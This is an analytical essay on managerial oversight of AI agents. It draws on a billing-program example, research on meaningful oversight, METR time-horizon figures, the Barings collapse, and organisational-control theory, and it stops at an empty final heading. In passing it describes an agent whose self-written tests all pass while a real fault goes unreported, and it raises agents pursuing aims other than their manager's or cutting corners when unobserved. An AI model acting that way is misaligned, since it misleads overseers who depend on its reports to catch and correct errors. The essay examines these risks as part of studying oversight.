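# Can People Manage AI Agents They Do Not Understand?

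## What managerial oversight is, and what there is to understand about an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and then plans and takes many steps with software tools, without a person choosing each step. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents as systems that pursue complex goals "with only limited human oversight". Companies use them to produce software and to run parts of the business, and the employee in charge of an agent often could not do its work. That employee's job is managerial oversight, which means setting a subordinate's aims, learning what it does, judging it, correcting or stopping it, and answering for the result. A subordinate here is any person or AI that carries out delegated work.

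In an invented but ordinary case, the head of billing at a wholesale firm has never written code. At one o'clock she asks a coding agent for a program that matches incoming payments to open invoices and emails a reminder to every customer who is late. The agent reads the firm's files, drafts the program, runs it, fixes what breaks and writes its own tests. Twice it sends her an approval prompt, a request for permission before it takes a step. One is to install a software library, and the other is to connect to the customer database. She approves both with little idea of what refusing would have meant. At half past four the agent reports that the program works and that all 61 tests pass, and she has to decide whether to switch it on.

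The program ignores the credit note when a customer returns goods in one month and pays in the next, so some customers who owe nothing will receive a demand for payment. This fault is missing from the agent's report because none of the 61 tests covers it.

All five acts of oversight occur in that afternoon, some only in a limited way. She set the aims when she typed her request, but forgot about credit notes. She learned what the agent was doing from two prompts and a summary. She is about to judge the work, and she can still correct it by sending it back or leaving it off. If the reminders go out wrong, she will have to explain it to the customers and her director.

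The authority that the head of billing gave the agent came from the firm. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish the delegator, who supplies the objective and the legitimate authority to pursue it, from the human operator, who approves, monitors or takes over on the delegator's behalf. Here the firm is the delegator and the head of billing is the operator. Zhu and Cai make this distinction partly to counter the common inference that somebody is in control because an operator has a takeover button.

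### A test for meaningful oversight

Laws and ethical guidelines call for human oversight that is "effective" or "meaningful". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the two words as synonyms and ties both to a purpose. People want oversight mainly because it should reduce risk, so oversight is effective to the degree that it does. It is therefore meaningful if outcomes are better with the overseer than they would have been without one. An overseer who approves everything fails this test, however senior they are.

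For the checking part of the job, the test comes down to arithmetic:

*value of the check = (chance of an error × chance that the overseer notices it × chance that she corrects it in time × harm) − cost of false alarms*

Suppose that one in twenty programs like this one contains a serious error. An error costs the firm $20,000 in lost customers and staff time, not counting the repair, which the firm must pay for either way. Suppose too that the head of billing notices 40 percent of serious errors and acts in time on 80 percent of those she notices. On average she prevents 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.80 × $20,000 = $320 of harm per program. She also sends back 5 percent of the sound programs, and each needless delay costs $1,000, for an average cost of 0.95 × 0.05 × $1,000 = $47.50 per program. Her check is therefore worth about $270 a program, before subtracting her wages. These numbers are made up,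 and the 40 percent is the most doubtful, because people who supervise reliable machines tend to stop looking.

If the firm replaced her with a coin and sent work back on heads, it would flag half of all faulty programs, compared with the 40 percent she notices. If the correction again came in time in 80 percent of those cases, the firm would avert 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.80 × $20,000 = $400 of harm per program, more than she does. But it would also send back half of the sound programs, at an average cost of $475 per program, so it would lose an average of $75 per program. A high catch rate on its own therefore proves little, because the overseer has to be able to tell bad work from good.

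Because the chances multiply, oversight has no benefit if any one of them is zero. If the program starts emailing customers as soon as the agent finishes it, even the most observant person in the firm has no chance to stop it first. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) make this point in *When Agents Act Unwatched* about checkpoints, the moments when a person or a rule can halt an agent. A checkpoint that comes after the payment or the message "records consent too late". They reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. They could clearly see how the agent reaches its tools in 40 of them, how the system records what the agent does in 37, where the checkpoints are in only 6, and how anyone would recover from a wrong action in 2. Companies may have controls that they do not publish, so these counts measure only what outsiders can see.

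The formula also leaves out everything that happens before the work begins. If the head of billing had mentioned credit notes at one o'clock, the chance of a serious error might have fallen from 5 percent to 3 percent. That would have cut the expected harm by $400, more than all her checking averts. Setting aims is one of the five acts, so mentioning credit notes counts as meaningful oversight too, and it does not depend on her ability to read code.

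### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues name four conditions, and they hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all of them.

The first is causal power, which means she must be able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that does not work, or objecting in a workplace where nobody acts on objections. An option can be unattractive and still be real. The head of billing could have refused the database connection, though that would have ended the afternoon's work, and she can still leave the program off.

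She must also have epistemic access, which Sterz and colleagues define as sufficient knowledge of her decision situation. This includes knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it, what effects her actions would have, and which outcome would be best. There may be much she doesn't know, as long as she knows enough to achieve the purpose of the oversight.

Self-control, in their sense, is the overseer's ability to choose any of the courses open to her and follow through, which includes keeping her attention on the job. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where nothing happens for hours, will lose focus even if her character is sound. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore treats self-control as depending partly on how employers design the job, and recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and some autonomy.

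Finally, the head of billing needs fitting intentions, which means she has to want to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else the decision affects. Malice is rare, and a conflict of roles is a more likely reason to fail this requirement. If she has promised her director a working program by Friday, she would rather not find the faults she should be looking for.

These conditions correspond fairly well to the terms of the formula. Epistemic access determines how often she notices an error and how often she raises a false alarm. Causal power determines whether she can correct the error in time. A lapse of attention or will weakens both. Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so an overseer counts as effective if she is effective enough for the setting. A program that sets drug doses needs more effective oversight than a reminder program does.

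Their account also bears on the fifth act, answering for the result. On their view, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are exactly the conditions of moral responsibility, so they define an effective overseer as someone who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. It follows that a manager who could not have known about an error is not morally responsible for it, even if the organisation formally puts that manager in charge. They caution against applying this to law. People seem to see their own responsibility in a similar way. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

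The head of billing has causal power and may also have self-control and the right intentions. Her difficulty is epistemic access, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of it an overseer needs. They say expertise in the overseen task helps, as when an experienced physician spots a wrong diagnosis that a novice would miss, but they do not require it. How much she must understand therefore depends on what "understand" means.

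### Four kinds of understanding

It covers at least four different things.

Domain understanding is knowing the work well enough to tell good from bad. The head of billing has half of it, because she knows better than anyone else in the building what a correct reminder looks like but would not recognise a badly written program.

Understanding of reasons is knowing why the subordinate took one step rather than another, such as why the agent tested for duplicate payments rather than credit notes. Behavioural understanding is the ability to predict what the subordinate will do, including where it will fail. A manager who has given an agent fifty tasks may know that it handles spreadsheets well and makes mistakes with dates, without knowing why. Mechanistic understanding is knowing how the subordinate's internal workings produce its behaviour. In an AI agent, those workings are the computations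 inside the model. Neither the head of billing nor anyone else at her firm has mechanistic understanding of the agent.

These can be separated more easily than one might expect, as the example of a chess computer shows. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how a human opponent might predict the computer's next move, and described three strategies, which he called stances.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. For a computer, this is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. It is also the only stance from which anyone can predict a breakdown. Someone taking the design stance works from the program and assumes that every part does its job, so the prediction holds as long as nothing malfunctions. Someone taking the intentional stance ignores the machine's inner workings. They credit it with goals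 (checkmate, winning pieces) and information (where the pieces stand), assume that it is rational, and work out the best move given those goals and that information.

Dennett observed that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's best hope was to take the intentional stance and treat the machine rather like an intelligent human player. The opponent's calculation was the same whether or not the machine "really" had beliefs and desires. No single stance is the right one, since people can switch depending on what they are doing with the machine. The opponent takes the intentional stance, the person redesigning the machine takes the design stance, and the repairman takes the physical stance.

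The stances correspond loosely but usefully to the four kinds of understanding. Someone who can work from the physical or the design stance has mechanistic understanding. The intentional stance explains behaviour by giving reasons for it. All the stances are used to predict behaviour, but a person can also predict it without them, by keeping a record of past results. Domain understanding concerns chess rather than the computer.

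The engineer who wrote a chess program may play chess badly. A grandmaster who has never seen its code can judge its moves and often explain the purpose of a move. The club secretary, who barely knows the rules but has logged four hundred of the program's games, may be the only one who can say that it loses long endgames. Each of these people knows something the others do not, and any of them might be put in charge of the program.

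Intentional prediction requires a manager to have some understanding of the domain, because she has to work out what the best move would be. Dennett conceded that his own predictions might fail if he was "not so good as the computer" at finding that move. The head of billing can correctly say that the agent wrote tests because it was trying to make the program work, but she learns almost nothing from this, since she cannot work out which tests a competent programmer would have written.

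The other qualification is that the intentional stance assumes the machine's design is as good as it could be for its goals, so its predictions go wrong where the design is weak. Those weak spots are mostly what an overseer is there to catch. A manager who thinks of the agent as a sensible colleague, for example, will expect it to have handled credit notes sensibly. Dennett's remedy was to start by assuming the machine is highly rational and to lower that estimate wherever its performance reveals flaws. In effect, this adds behavioural understanding to an understanding of reasons.

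Behavioural understanding also has a limit, because it may not carry over from one setting to another. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had Claude run a small office shop, an experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues recount. The agent found suppliers for the speciality drinks that staff requested, but it also kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost. A later version, with better models and tools, did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then went to the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Today's models are considerably stronger, but anyone who had learned to predict that agent among Anthropic's staff would have been badly wrong about it among journalists, who had different ideas about what to ask it for.

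### How long agents work alone in late 2026

The billing program is a small job by current standards. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. The researchers, writing for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, found it doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

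Fithian (2026) explains in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's 50 percent horizon is the length of task a model completes with 50 percent probability, where length is the time humans take to do the task. The 27 hours are therefore how long the work takes humans, not how long the agent runs, and the model fails half the time at that length. Zhu and Cai add that a horizon is not the time for which anyone can safely leave an agent unattended.

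The exact time horizons are also less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis including the uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

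METR also set tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Figures from real workplaces are lower and more uneven. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and its researchers often run several agents at once. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to pause. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports later OpenAI figures, in which agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on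 training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared workplace horizons with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap is presumably because real work is messier than benchmark tasks. For a manager, this means that an agent may do a day's skilled work correctly and then fail at something that looks no harder, and she may have no way of telling beforehand whether it will succeed or fail.

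### Three views of the manager's position

People who accept everything so far can still disagree about whether the head of billing manages her agent. One view is that she manages it only if she understands its reasoning, because someone who does not know why a subordinate acted cannot properly judge or correct what it did. Another is that she does not need to understand its reasoning, because she can use outcome control (setting goals and measuring results) instead of process control (prescribing or watching how the agent does the work). A third is that overseeing AI agents is a job for organisations and automated checks, not for a single person.

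## The view that oversight requires understanding the subordinate's reasoning

If the head of billing had given the job to a newly hired programmer, her director might have asked how she knew the program was ready. "He told me all the tests passed" would be a poor answer. People who think oversight requires understanding hold that it is no better when the programmer is an AI agent. Their argument runs as follows:

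1. To oversee a subordinate is to be able to tell when its work needs correcting.
2. Results alone often do not show this.
3. So the overseer must grasp why the subordinate acted as it did.
4. An overseer who cannot do that holds authority in name only.

The opening claim is close to a definition, and the arithmetic of checking supports it, but the claim leaves out setting aims. A manager may also be "able to tell" with someone else's help. A hospital director who doubts a surgeon can ask another surgeon. But she has to have the doubts first, and someone who cannot tell good work from bad will often not know when to ask.

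The claim about results is also sound. The fault in the reminder program will show up only when a customer complains, which is too late. If nobody returns any goods next month, the program will work perfectly, but only by luck. The only results the head of billing has seen so far come from tests that the agent wrote for its own program. In 1995, a London bank learned that results can be badly misleading when the subordinate reports them.

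### Barings

Barings was more than 230 years old when it collapsed that February. The official British inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), traced the losses to Nick Leeson, the general manager and head trader of the bank's futures business in Singapore.

Leeson's authorised business, arbitrage, was simple. Futures contracts on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares, traded in both Singapore and Osaka, sometimes at slightly different prices. His job was to buy in the cheaper market, sell at the same time in the more expensive one, and reverse both trades when the gap closed. If the index fell, his loss on one contract would roughly match his gain on the other, so the bank ran little risk.

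In fact he was betting on which way the markets would move, and losing. He hid the losses in an account numbered 88888, which a consultant had removed from the daily reports to London at his request. He also had staff alter the recorded prices of trades, so that the authorised accounts showed profits and account 88888 took the losses. Five such trades in January 1995 added a net 2.2 billion yen to the profits that London saw. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that quotes the inquiry at length, gives both sets of figures:

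| Period | Profit Leeson reported | What he actually made |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | −£21 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | −£185 million |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | −£619 million |

Barings's managers saw the reported profits and proposed a bonus of $720,000 for 1994. Someone who understood the trade would have taken the same figures as a warning. Any bank could do this kind of arbitrage, and when many do, their trades close the price gap, so the profits ought to be modest. Yet according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), the arbitrage at one point brought in over 60 percent of the revenue of Barings's worldwide derivatives business (futures, options and similar contracts).

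The chairman, Peter Baring, told the inquiry that he had found the earnings "pleasantly surprising". His deputy, Andrew Tuckey, recalled some discussion of whether they could last: "if we can do it, can't somebody else do it?" That was the right question, but he next considered how Barings could protect its position. Two of Leeson's direct superiors attributed the profits to a competitive advantage. *Not Just One Man* quotes the inquiry's response that anyone could compete on these exchanges, and that the explanation pointed to "a lack of understanding of the nature of the business". Inspectors in Singapore also found "a general lack of understanding of the futures business" among senior executives, according to the South China Morning Post. In the Chartered Management Institute's *Nick Leeson*, Leeson says that his managers asked no hard questions because they did not understand what he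 was doing, though he has an obvious interest in sharing the blame.

Even honest accounts could have misled them for a while. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that at one point in early February 1995 Leeson had won back everything he had lost since the start of the year. Anyone who judged him on his true results for those weeks would have seen a trader breaking even, though his bets were large enough to destroy the bank by the end of the month.

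So Barings supports the claim that results alone often do not show when a subordinate needs correcting. It is much less clear that the case also shows that the overseer must understand why the subordinate acted. The investigators reconstructed two and a half years of hidden trading but could not determine Leeson's motives, as the Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament (Hansard, 1995). Leeson's managers needed enough domain understanding to know roughly what arbitrage can earn, but they did not need to know his motives either.

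Simple book-keeping would also have been enough. In January and February 1995 Barings sent $835 million to Singapore to cover Leeson's positions. His office usually asked for a round sum, split equally between clients' trades and the bank's own, although the two could hardly have needed the same amount day after day. A treasury manager told the inquiry that the department's reaction had been "this cannot be right". The group treasurer also noticed the pattern, but he blamed sloppy record-keeping in Singapore, and London kept paying. According to Hansard, the Chancellor believed that if managers had examined the information behind the requests, they should have discovered that it was meaningless.

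The inquiry's first lesson for management was that managers have a duty "to understand fully the businesses they manage". Company law places a related duty on directors. But according to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the inquiry also concluded that the complexity of the business was not to blame, and that people had failed to do their jobs. Leeson ran both the trading desk and the back office, which recorded and settled his trades. The bank's internal auditors warned about this in August 1994, but he kept both roles. A separate back office might have exposed him even to managers who knew nothing about futures.

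There are two further reasons not to rely too heavily on the Barings case. The bank's executives were experienced bankers who could have learned how index arbitrage works in an afternoon, whereas the head of billing cannot learn to program that quickly. The case therefore shows the danger of skipping understanding that is easy to get. It is also a single disaster, and nobody investigates banks whose managers understood just as little but whose traders were honest.

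### Authority in name only

Those luckier managers are a problem for the argument's conclusion. Things went well for them, even though it is hard to say in what sense they were in charge if they did not understand what their traders were doing.

In *Bureaucracy*, a chapter published after his death in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber described politicians in much the same position. Officials in a modern administration are thoroughly trained in a special field and give it their full working capacity. The minister above them has the right to command but usually lacks their training, which makes him a dilettante among experts. Weber saw a similar weakness in voters who elect their officials. As laymen, they can judge a candidate's expertise "only in terms of experience, and hence only after his service".

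The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) later turned this into a model in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They follow Weber in attributing the gap between the two to information.

In the model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one project out of several, or none. At the start all the projects look alike. One would suit the superior best and bring her a benefit *B*. One would suit the subordinate best, perhaps because it is less work or better for his career. At least one would be a disaster, bad enough that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. Three quantities then determine what happens:

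- *E* is the chance that the superior is informed, meaning that she has found out what every project is worth.
- *e* is the chance that the subordinate is informed in the same way.
- *α* (alpha) is congruence, or how far what the subordinate pursues agrees with what the superior wants. It is the fraction of *B* that she can expect if his favourite project goes ahead. In the simplest version it is the chance that they have the same favourite.

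With probability *E* the superior is informed. She picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate proposes, and receives *B*.

With probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, she is uninformed and he is informed, so he proposes his favourite project. She could refuse and get nothing, choose another project blindly and risk picking the disaster, or approve his proposal and get *αB* on average. Since *α* is greater than zero, approving is her best choice. Rubber-stamping, or approving whatever the subordinate proposes, is therefore rational in the model, and it gives him real authority even though she keeps formal authority.

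If neither of them is informed, nothing happens and she gets nothing. Before subtracting what it costs her to inform herself, her expected benefit is therefore:

*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B*

In one example, a superior is informed a tenth of the time (*E* = 0.1) and her subordinate nine-tenths of the time (*e* = 0.9). She can expect 0.1*B* + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8*B* = 0.748*B* if congruence is high (*α* = 0.8), and 0.1*B* + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3*B* = 0.343*B* if it is low (*α* = 0.3).

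In both cases the subordinate in effect decides 81 percent of the time and the superior 10 percent. An outsider who watched the superior sign things could not tell the two cases apart, but she does more than twice as well in one of them. How well she does depends mostly on whether her subordinate happens to want what she wants. Barings's managers behaved as though they were in a high-congruence case, such as a bank full of honest traders.

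In the model, the superior's gain from understanding more is (1 − *eα*)*B* times the increase in *E*. This gain is larger when she can trust her subordinate less. If she becomes informed 20 percent of the time instead of 10, she gains 0.028*B* when congruence is high and 0.073*B* when it is low. To do as well with the low-congruence subordinate as she does with the high-congruence one when informed 10 percent of the time, she would have to be informed about 65 percent of the time. But Aghion and Tirole also argue that a subordinate who expects the superior to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. That effect depends on human incentives and may not apply to an AI agent.

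"Authority in name only" is therefore usually an accurate description of who makes the decisions, but it does not reliably indicate how they turn out. A superior who gets three-quarters of the best possible result without understanding much may be quite content, although she did little to bring it about.

An uninformed superior's formal authority can still have value if one of the model's assumptions is changed. She rubber-stamps because Aghion and Tirole assume that an informed subordinate's proposal never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. In a footnote, they relax this assumption and suppose that one of the projects the subordinate might want would cause her a loss. If his information is "hard", meaning that she can verify it at no cost once he has passed it on, she can withhold approval until he has ruled out the harmful project.

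Many managers of AI agents could do this. Before turning the program on, the head of billing can have the agent run it on last year's invoices without sending any emails, then check the list of people it would have chased. She doesn't need to understand code to do that, but she does need to know to look for customers who returned goods. Leeson's office had only one outside client of its own, and his managers in London could have asked him to name the clients whose trades they were paying for.

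Another feature of the model matters more for the argument about reasoning. The informed superior knows what the projects are worth to her. She learns nothing about why her subordinate prefers the one he proposes, and she doesn't need to. What the model formalises is the value of something like domain understanding. It also simply supplies the value of *α*, which real managers have to work out for themselves, and here a subordinate's reasons are useful. If the agent says that it left credit notes out because they would have made the program slower to finish, its manager has learned something about what it pursues that will also apply to next week's task. (How far anyone can believe an agent's account of itself is a separate matter.)

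### Managers who know the work

Some researchers have tried to measure what a boss's knowledge is worth by comparing bosses who know the work with bosses who don't.

*Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011) examined who ran the top 100 American hospitals in each of three fields (cancer, digestive disorders and heart care), using the 2009 *US News and World Report* rankings. Hospitals run by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher on the ranking's 100-point quality scale, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. In cancer, they averaged 31.6, compared with 23.6 for the others. Hospital size did not explain the gap. The gap also remained when the analysis included only hospitals that appeared in just one of the three lists, so it was not due only to a few famous institutions.

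Goodall says this does not prove doctors make better leaders. The data come from a single point in time, so they cannot rule out that the best hospitals seek out doctors to lead them, or that doctors prefer to run the best hospitals. Part of each score comes from a survey in which physicians rate hospitals by reputation, and they may favor hospitals run by physicians. AAOS's *Physician-Led Orthopaedic Hospitals Score Higher on Quality Rankings* reports that an analysis of 200 top orthopaedic hospitals found a similar pattern in 2024, but the analysis used the same magazine's rankings, so it does little to settle these doubts.

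If doctors do run hospitals better, their broad familiarity with medicine is a more likely cause than an understanding of individual decisions. A former heart surgeon who runs a hospital does not know why one of her cancer specialists chose a particular drug, but she knows what good medicine looks like, how doctors tend to go wrong and which excuses to disbelieve.

Artz, Goodall and Oswald (2014), in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being*, studied supervisors closer to the work, using about 27,000 survey responses from young American workers in five years between 1979 and 1988. The workers rated their supervisor's competence and their own job satisfaction on four-point scales. Those with the most competent supervisors were nearly a full point more satisfied than those with the least competent, and competence predicted satisfaction more strongly than pay did.

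Cheerful people might rate everything highly, so the researchers also followed the same workers over time. Among those who stayed in the same job at the same workplace, each one-step rise in the supervisor's rating went with a rise of 0.12 points in satisfaction, compared with 0.30 in the simple comparison between workers. Tracking the same people removes the effect of a cheerful temperament, but not of a bad year that lowers someone's opinion of both the job and the boss. The working paper said that a newly competent supervisor "greatly improves" well-being, but the journal version, *Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being* (2017), says only that supervisor competence and well-being are associated.

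A smaller British sample bears more directly on what a boss has to know. In 2000, about 1,600 workers said whether their supervisor could do their job if they were away, and whether the supervisor knew the supervisor's own job well. Workers who gave the highest answer to the first question were 0.4 points more satisfied, on a seven-point scale, than those who gave the lowest. When Artz and colleagues included both questions in the same calculation, that gap fell to less than 0.2 points, while the gap for knowing the supervisor's own job was more than 0.8. So these workers mostly valued skill at supervising, which only partly overlaps with skill at the work itself.

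All of this evidence concerns how much people like their jobs. It is reasonable evidence that competent bosses matter to human employees, who need advice and fair treatment, but very weak evidence about whether a manager would catch a coding agent's mistakes.

### The argument applied to AI agents

Some people who teach managers to use AI agents think managers need to understand them. MIT Sloan's *What effective AI leaders already know*, from November 2026, summarises a talk by two of the business school's professors, Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan. It says that leaders can often manage a technology without knowing much about how it works, but that AI is an exception and they need to understand agents "at an 'atomic level'". It also says that validating an agent's output takes much more time than building the agent, and that companies need domain experts to do this and should reward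 them for it.

These recommendations involve two kinds of understanding. A leader with a good mental model of how agents work has a rough mechanistic understanding. The article recommends this mainly because it helps leaders rethink their business instead of merely automating it, which is a different purpose from catching errors. The experts who validate the output contribute domain understanding. They may well be different people from the leader, in which case the company has both kinds of understanding but perhaps no single manager does. Neither recommendation requires anyone to know why an agent took a particular step.

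### Whether the argument proves too much

One objection is that no manager fully understands any employee. A director doesn't know why his head of billing phoned one late customer and wrote to another, let alone what went on in her brain. If oversight required full understanding, nobody could ever have managed anyone, so the argument for requiring it must contain a mistake. Defenders of outcome control add that this requirement holds AI agents to a standard people have never had to meet.

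The objection works against some kinds of understanding and not others, so it helps to ask what each step of the argument needs.

An overseer needs domain understanding to tell when work needs correcting, and most human managers have some. The director knows what a healthy set of accounts looks like. He would notice if customers stopped paying, and he would probably notice if they paid suspiciously fast. Seeing past misleading results also requires behavioural understanding, such as a sense of how often this employee is right and what she tends to overlook. Managers develop that over months of working with someone. Ordinary people can acquire both kinds of understanding, and the managers at Barings were unusual in having so little.

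No step of the argument requires a mechanistic understanding of the subordinate, and employers have always done without one. Such understanding is mainly useful for predicting breakdowns, as Dennett's repairman does, and a firm can leave that to specialists.

That leaves understanding of reasons, where the comparison with human employees helps the objector less than it first seems to. The director doesn't know why the head of billing phoned one customer and wrote to the other, but he could make a good guess: one is an old client who takes offence at letters, and the other never picks up the phone. He has dealt with customers himself, so he can reconstruct her reasoning and tell whether the reason she gives makes sense. Human managers get by without knowing most of their employees' reasons partly because they could work out many of them. The head of billing couldn't work out why the agent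 chose a particular software library, or recognise a bad reason if it gave her one.

Even so, she needs the agent's reasons only when she has no other good way to judge its work. If she can check the result herself, as she can with the list of customers the program would chase, it makes little difference why the agent wrote the program as it did. If the agent has done the same kind of task correctly two hundred times and the task has not changed, its record may be enough. Reasons matter most when the task is new, when she would notice any harm late or never, and when she does not know whether the agent is pursuing what she asked for or something that resembles it. Long tasks often have several of these features.

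Results alone are not enough, but requiring the overseer to understand the subordinate's reasoning is therefore too strong as a general rule. The overseer only needs to know enough about the work to recognise a bad result, or at least to know what proof to ask for, and enough about the subordinate to judge how far to trust it where she cannot check. Some human managers also fail to meet this requirement, but that is no objection to it, since Leeson's superiors held management titles and were still not overseeing him in any useful sense.

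By this standard, the head of billing can oversee who receives a reminder, but not the program's connection to the customer database. She approved that connection without being able to tell whether the agent had left customers' details open to anyone who looked, so her approval was only a formality.

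## The view that directing outcomes is enough

The head of billing can judge the list of customers her program would chase for payment without knowing why the agent wrote the code as it did. People who think controlling outcomes is enough point out that most management of experts works this way. A hospital board of accountants and lawyers decides which treatments to offer, then looks at survival rates and waiting times. A minister sets a target for new railway lines but could not design a signal. A couple tell a builder what kind of kitchen they want and call him back if the drawers don't close. None of these people follow the work, but few would deny that they are in charge of it.

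The management writer Peter Drucker turned this practice into a doctrine, management by objectives, in *The Practice of Management* (1954). A superior and a subordinate agree on what the subordinate should achieve, and the subordinate chooses how. Both judge the work by measures they agreed on beforehand. Drucker also recommended a "manager's letter", in which the subordinate writes down his superior's objectives, his own objectives, and the standards that apply to him, as he understands them. This reveals misunderstandings before they do any damage.

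An AI agent can write such a letter in seconds. If the head of billing had asked the agent at one o'clock to define a late customer, she might have noticed that its definition ignored credit notes.

If the purpose of oversight is to improve results, as Sterz and colleagues hold, then a manager who sets the right goals, sees the results in time and acts on them has done her job. But she can only do this if the results are observable.

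### When results are enough

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, began with a puzzle about a parts distributor. Its purchasing department had a staff of 22 and bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. Its warehouses, which only stored and shipped the items, needed about 1,400 people, 150 of them managers.

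Ouchi argued that purchasing officers did not have to know how a manufacturer made a part, because competing bids showed them a fair price. Warehouse foremen had to walk around and watch, because nobody could put a price on each task. Outcome control saves a great deal of supervision where it works.

To work out when directing outcomes is enough, Ouchi asked how well an organisation understands how its work produces results, and how well it can measure those results. Combining the two answers gives four cases. The last column of the table below applies his scheme to AI agents.

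| How work produces results | Measuring results | Ouchi's example | What to control | A task for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well understood | Easy | Apollo moon programme | Behaviour or results | Moving customer records to a new database |
| Well understood | Hard | Tin-can plant | Behaviour | Handling customers' bank details |
| Poorly understood | Easy | Fashion boutique | Results | Writing adverts for an online shop |
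| Poorly understood | Hard | Research laboratory | Neither; rely on shared values | Advising on products for the next ten years |

Apollo's engineers could specify every step of the flight, and anyone could see whether the capsule came back, so it was possible to control either the steps or the outcome. Ouchi says that organisations will normally prefer the cheaper kind of control, but a failure would have been so serious that hundreds of ground controllers monitored every step. Moving customer records also allows either kind, because the steps are standard and the firm can compare the two databases afterwards. If the firm keeps the old database, it can let the agent work and check the result at the end, but someone should watch the agent if it deletes the old records as it goes.

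A supervisor in the tin-can plant who sees every worker and machine doing the right thing knows the cans are good without looking at them. Cans are easy to inspect, though, so an agent handling bank details is a better example. The finished work does not show whether the agent left a copy of the details where outsiders could find it, but security specialists know which steps are safe. The firm should therefore use process control, by restricting what the agent can do and recording what it does.

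The case for outcome control is strongest in the boutique. Nobody can write rules for choosing next season's dresses, but the owner can see each buyer's sales and profit margins, how fast the stock sells, and how far the shop marks down what is left. She needs several measures because a buyer could raise sales by choosing dresses that sell at a loss. Similarly, the manager of an agent that writes adverts can count the orders and returns even if he doesn't know why one advert works better than another.

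Ouchi asked what the organisation knows, but with an AI agent it also matters who in the organisation knows it. A security engineer can judge both the steps and the result of connecting the billing program to the customer database, so for the engineer the task is like Ouchi's example of making tin cans. The head of billing can judge neither, so for her it is like his example of the research laboratory unless she brings in the engineer.

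### When the manager can judge neither the work nor the result

A discovery in a corporate laboratory may take ten to fifty years to prove its worth, and no set of rules leads to discoveries. Ouchi observed that laboratories therefore select scientists whose long training has taught them to care about the right things, then maintain those values through seminars, conferences and journal publication. Hospitals do much the same with doctors and nurses, treating their certificates as evidence of integrity as well as skill. Ouchi called this "clan" control.

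Clan control works only if the members want nearly the same things as the organisation. *Markets, bureaucracies and clans* (Ouchi, 1980) gives the condition as low "goal incongruence" and high "performance ambiguity", meaning that performance is hard to measure. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, congruence has to be high because the superior has almost nothing else to rely on.

An AI agent has not had a doctor's professional training and does not fear its colleagues' contempt. The developer's training would have to take the place of that upbringing, and the firm would need evidence that it had worked. Good results on easily checked tasks would be weak evidence, since an agent with quite different aims might produce them too. Tests in which the agent could cut corners without apparent risk of discovery would be better, but someone would have to repeat them whenever the developer changed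 the model. Ouchi says that clans cope badly with turnover, and changing the model is like replacing all of a hospital's doctors at once. A hospital that did this every few months could hardly rely on its doctors' shared habits.

The head of billing cannot produce such evidence herself, so for work of this kind she depends on the developer and on whoever tests its models. If the evidence is poor, she may do better to change the task. For example, a firm that asks an agent which products to develop over ten years will learn too late whether the advice was good, so it could instead ask for ten cheap products to try this spring and judge the advice by their sales.

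### What it costs to find out

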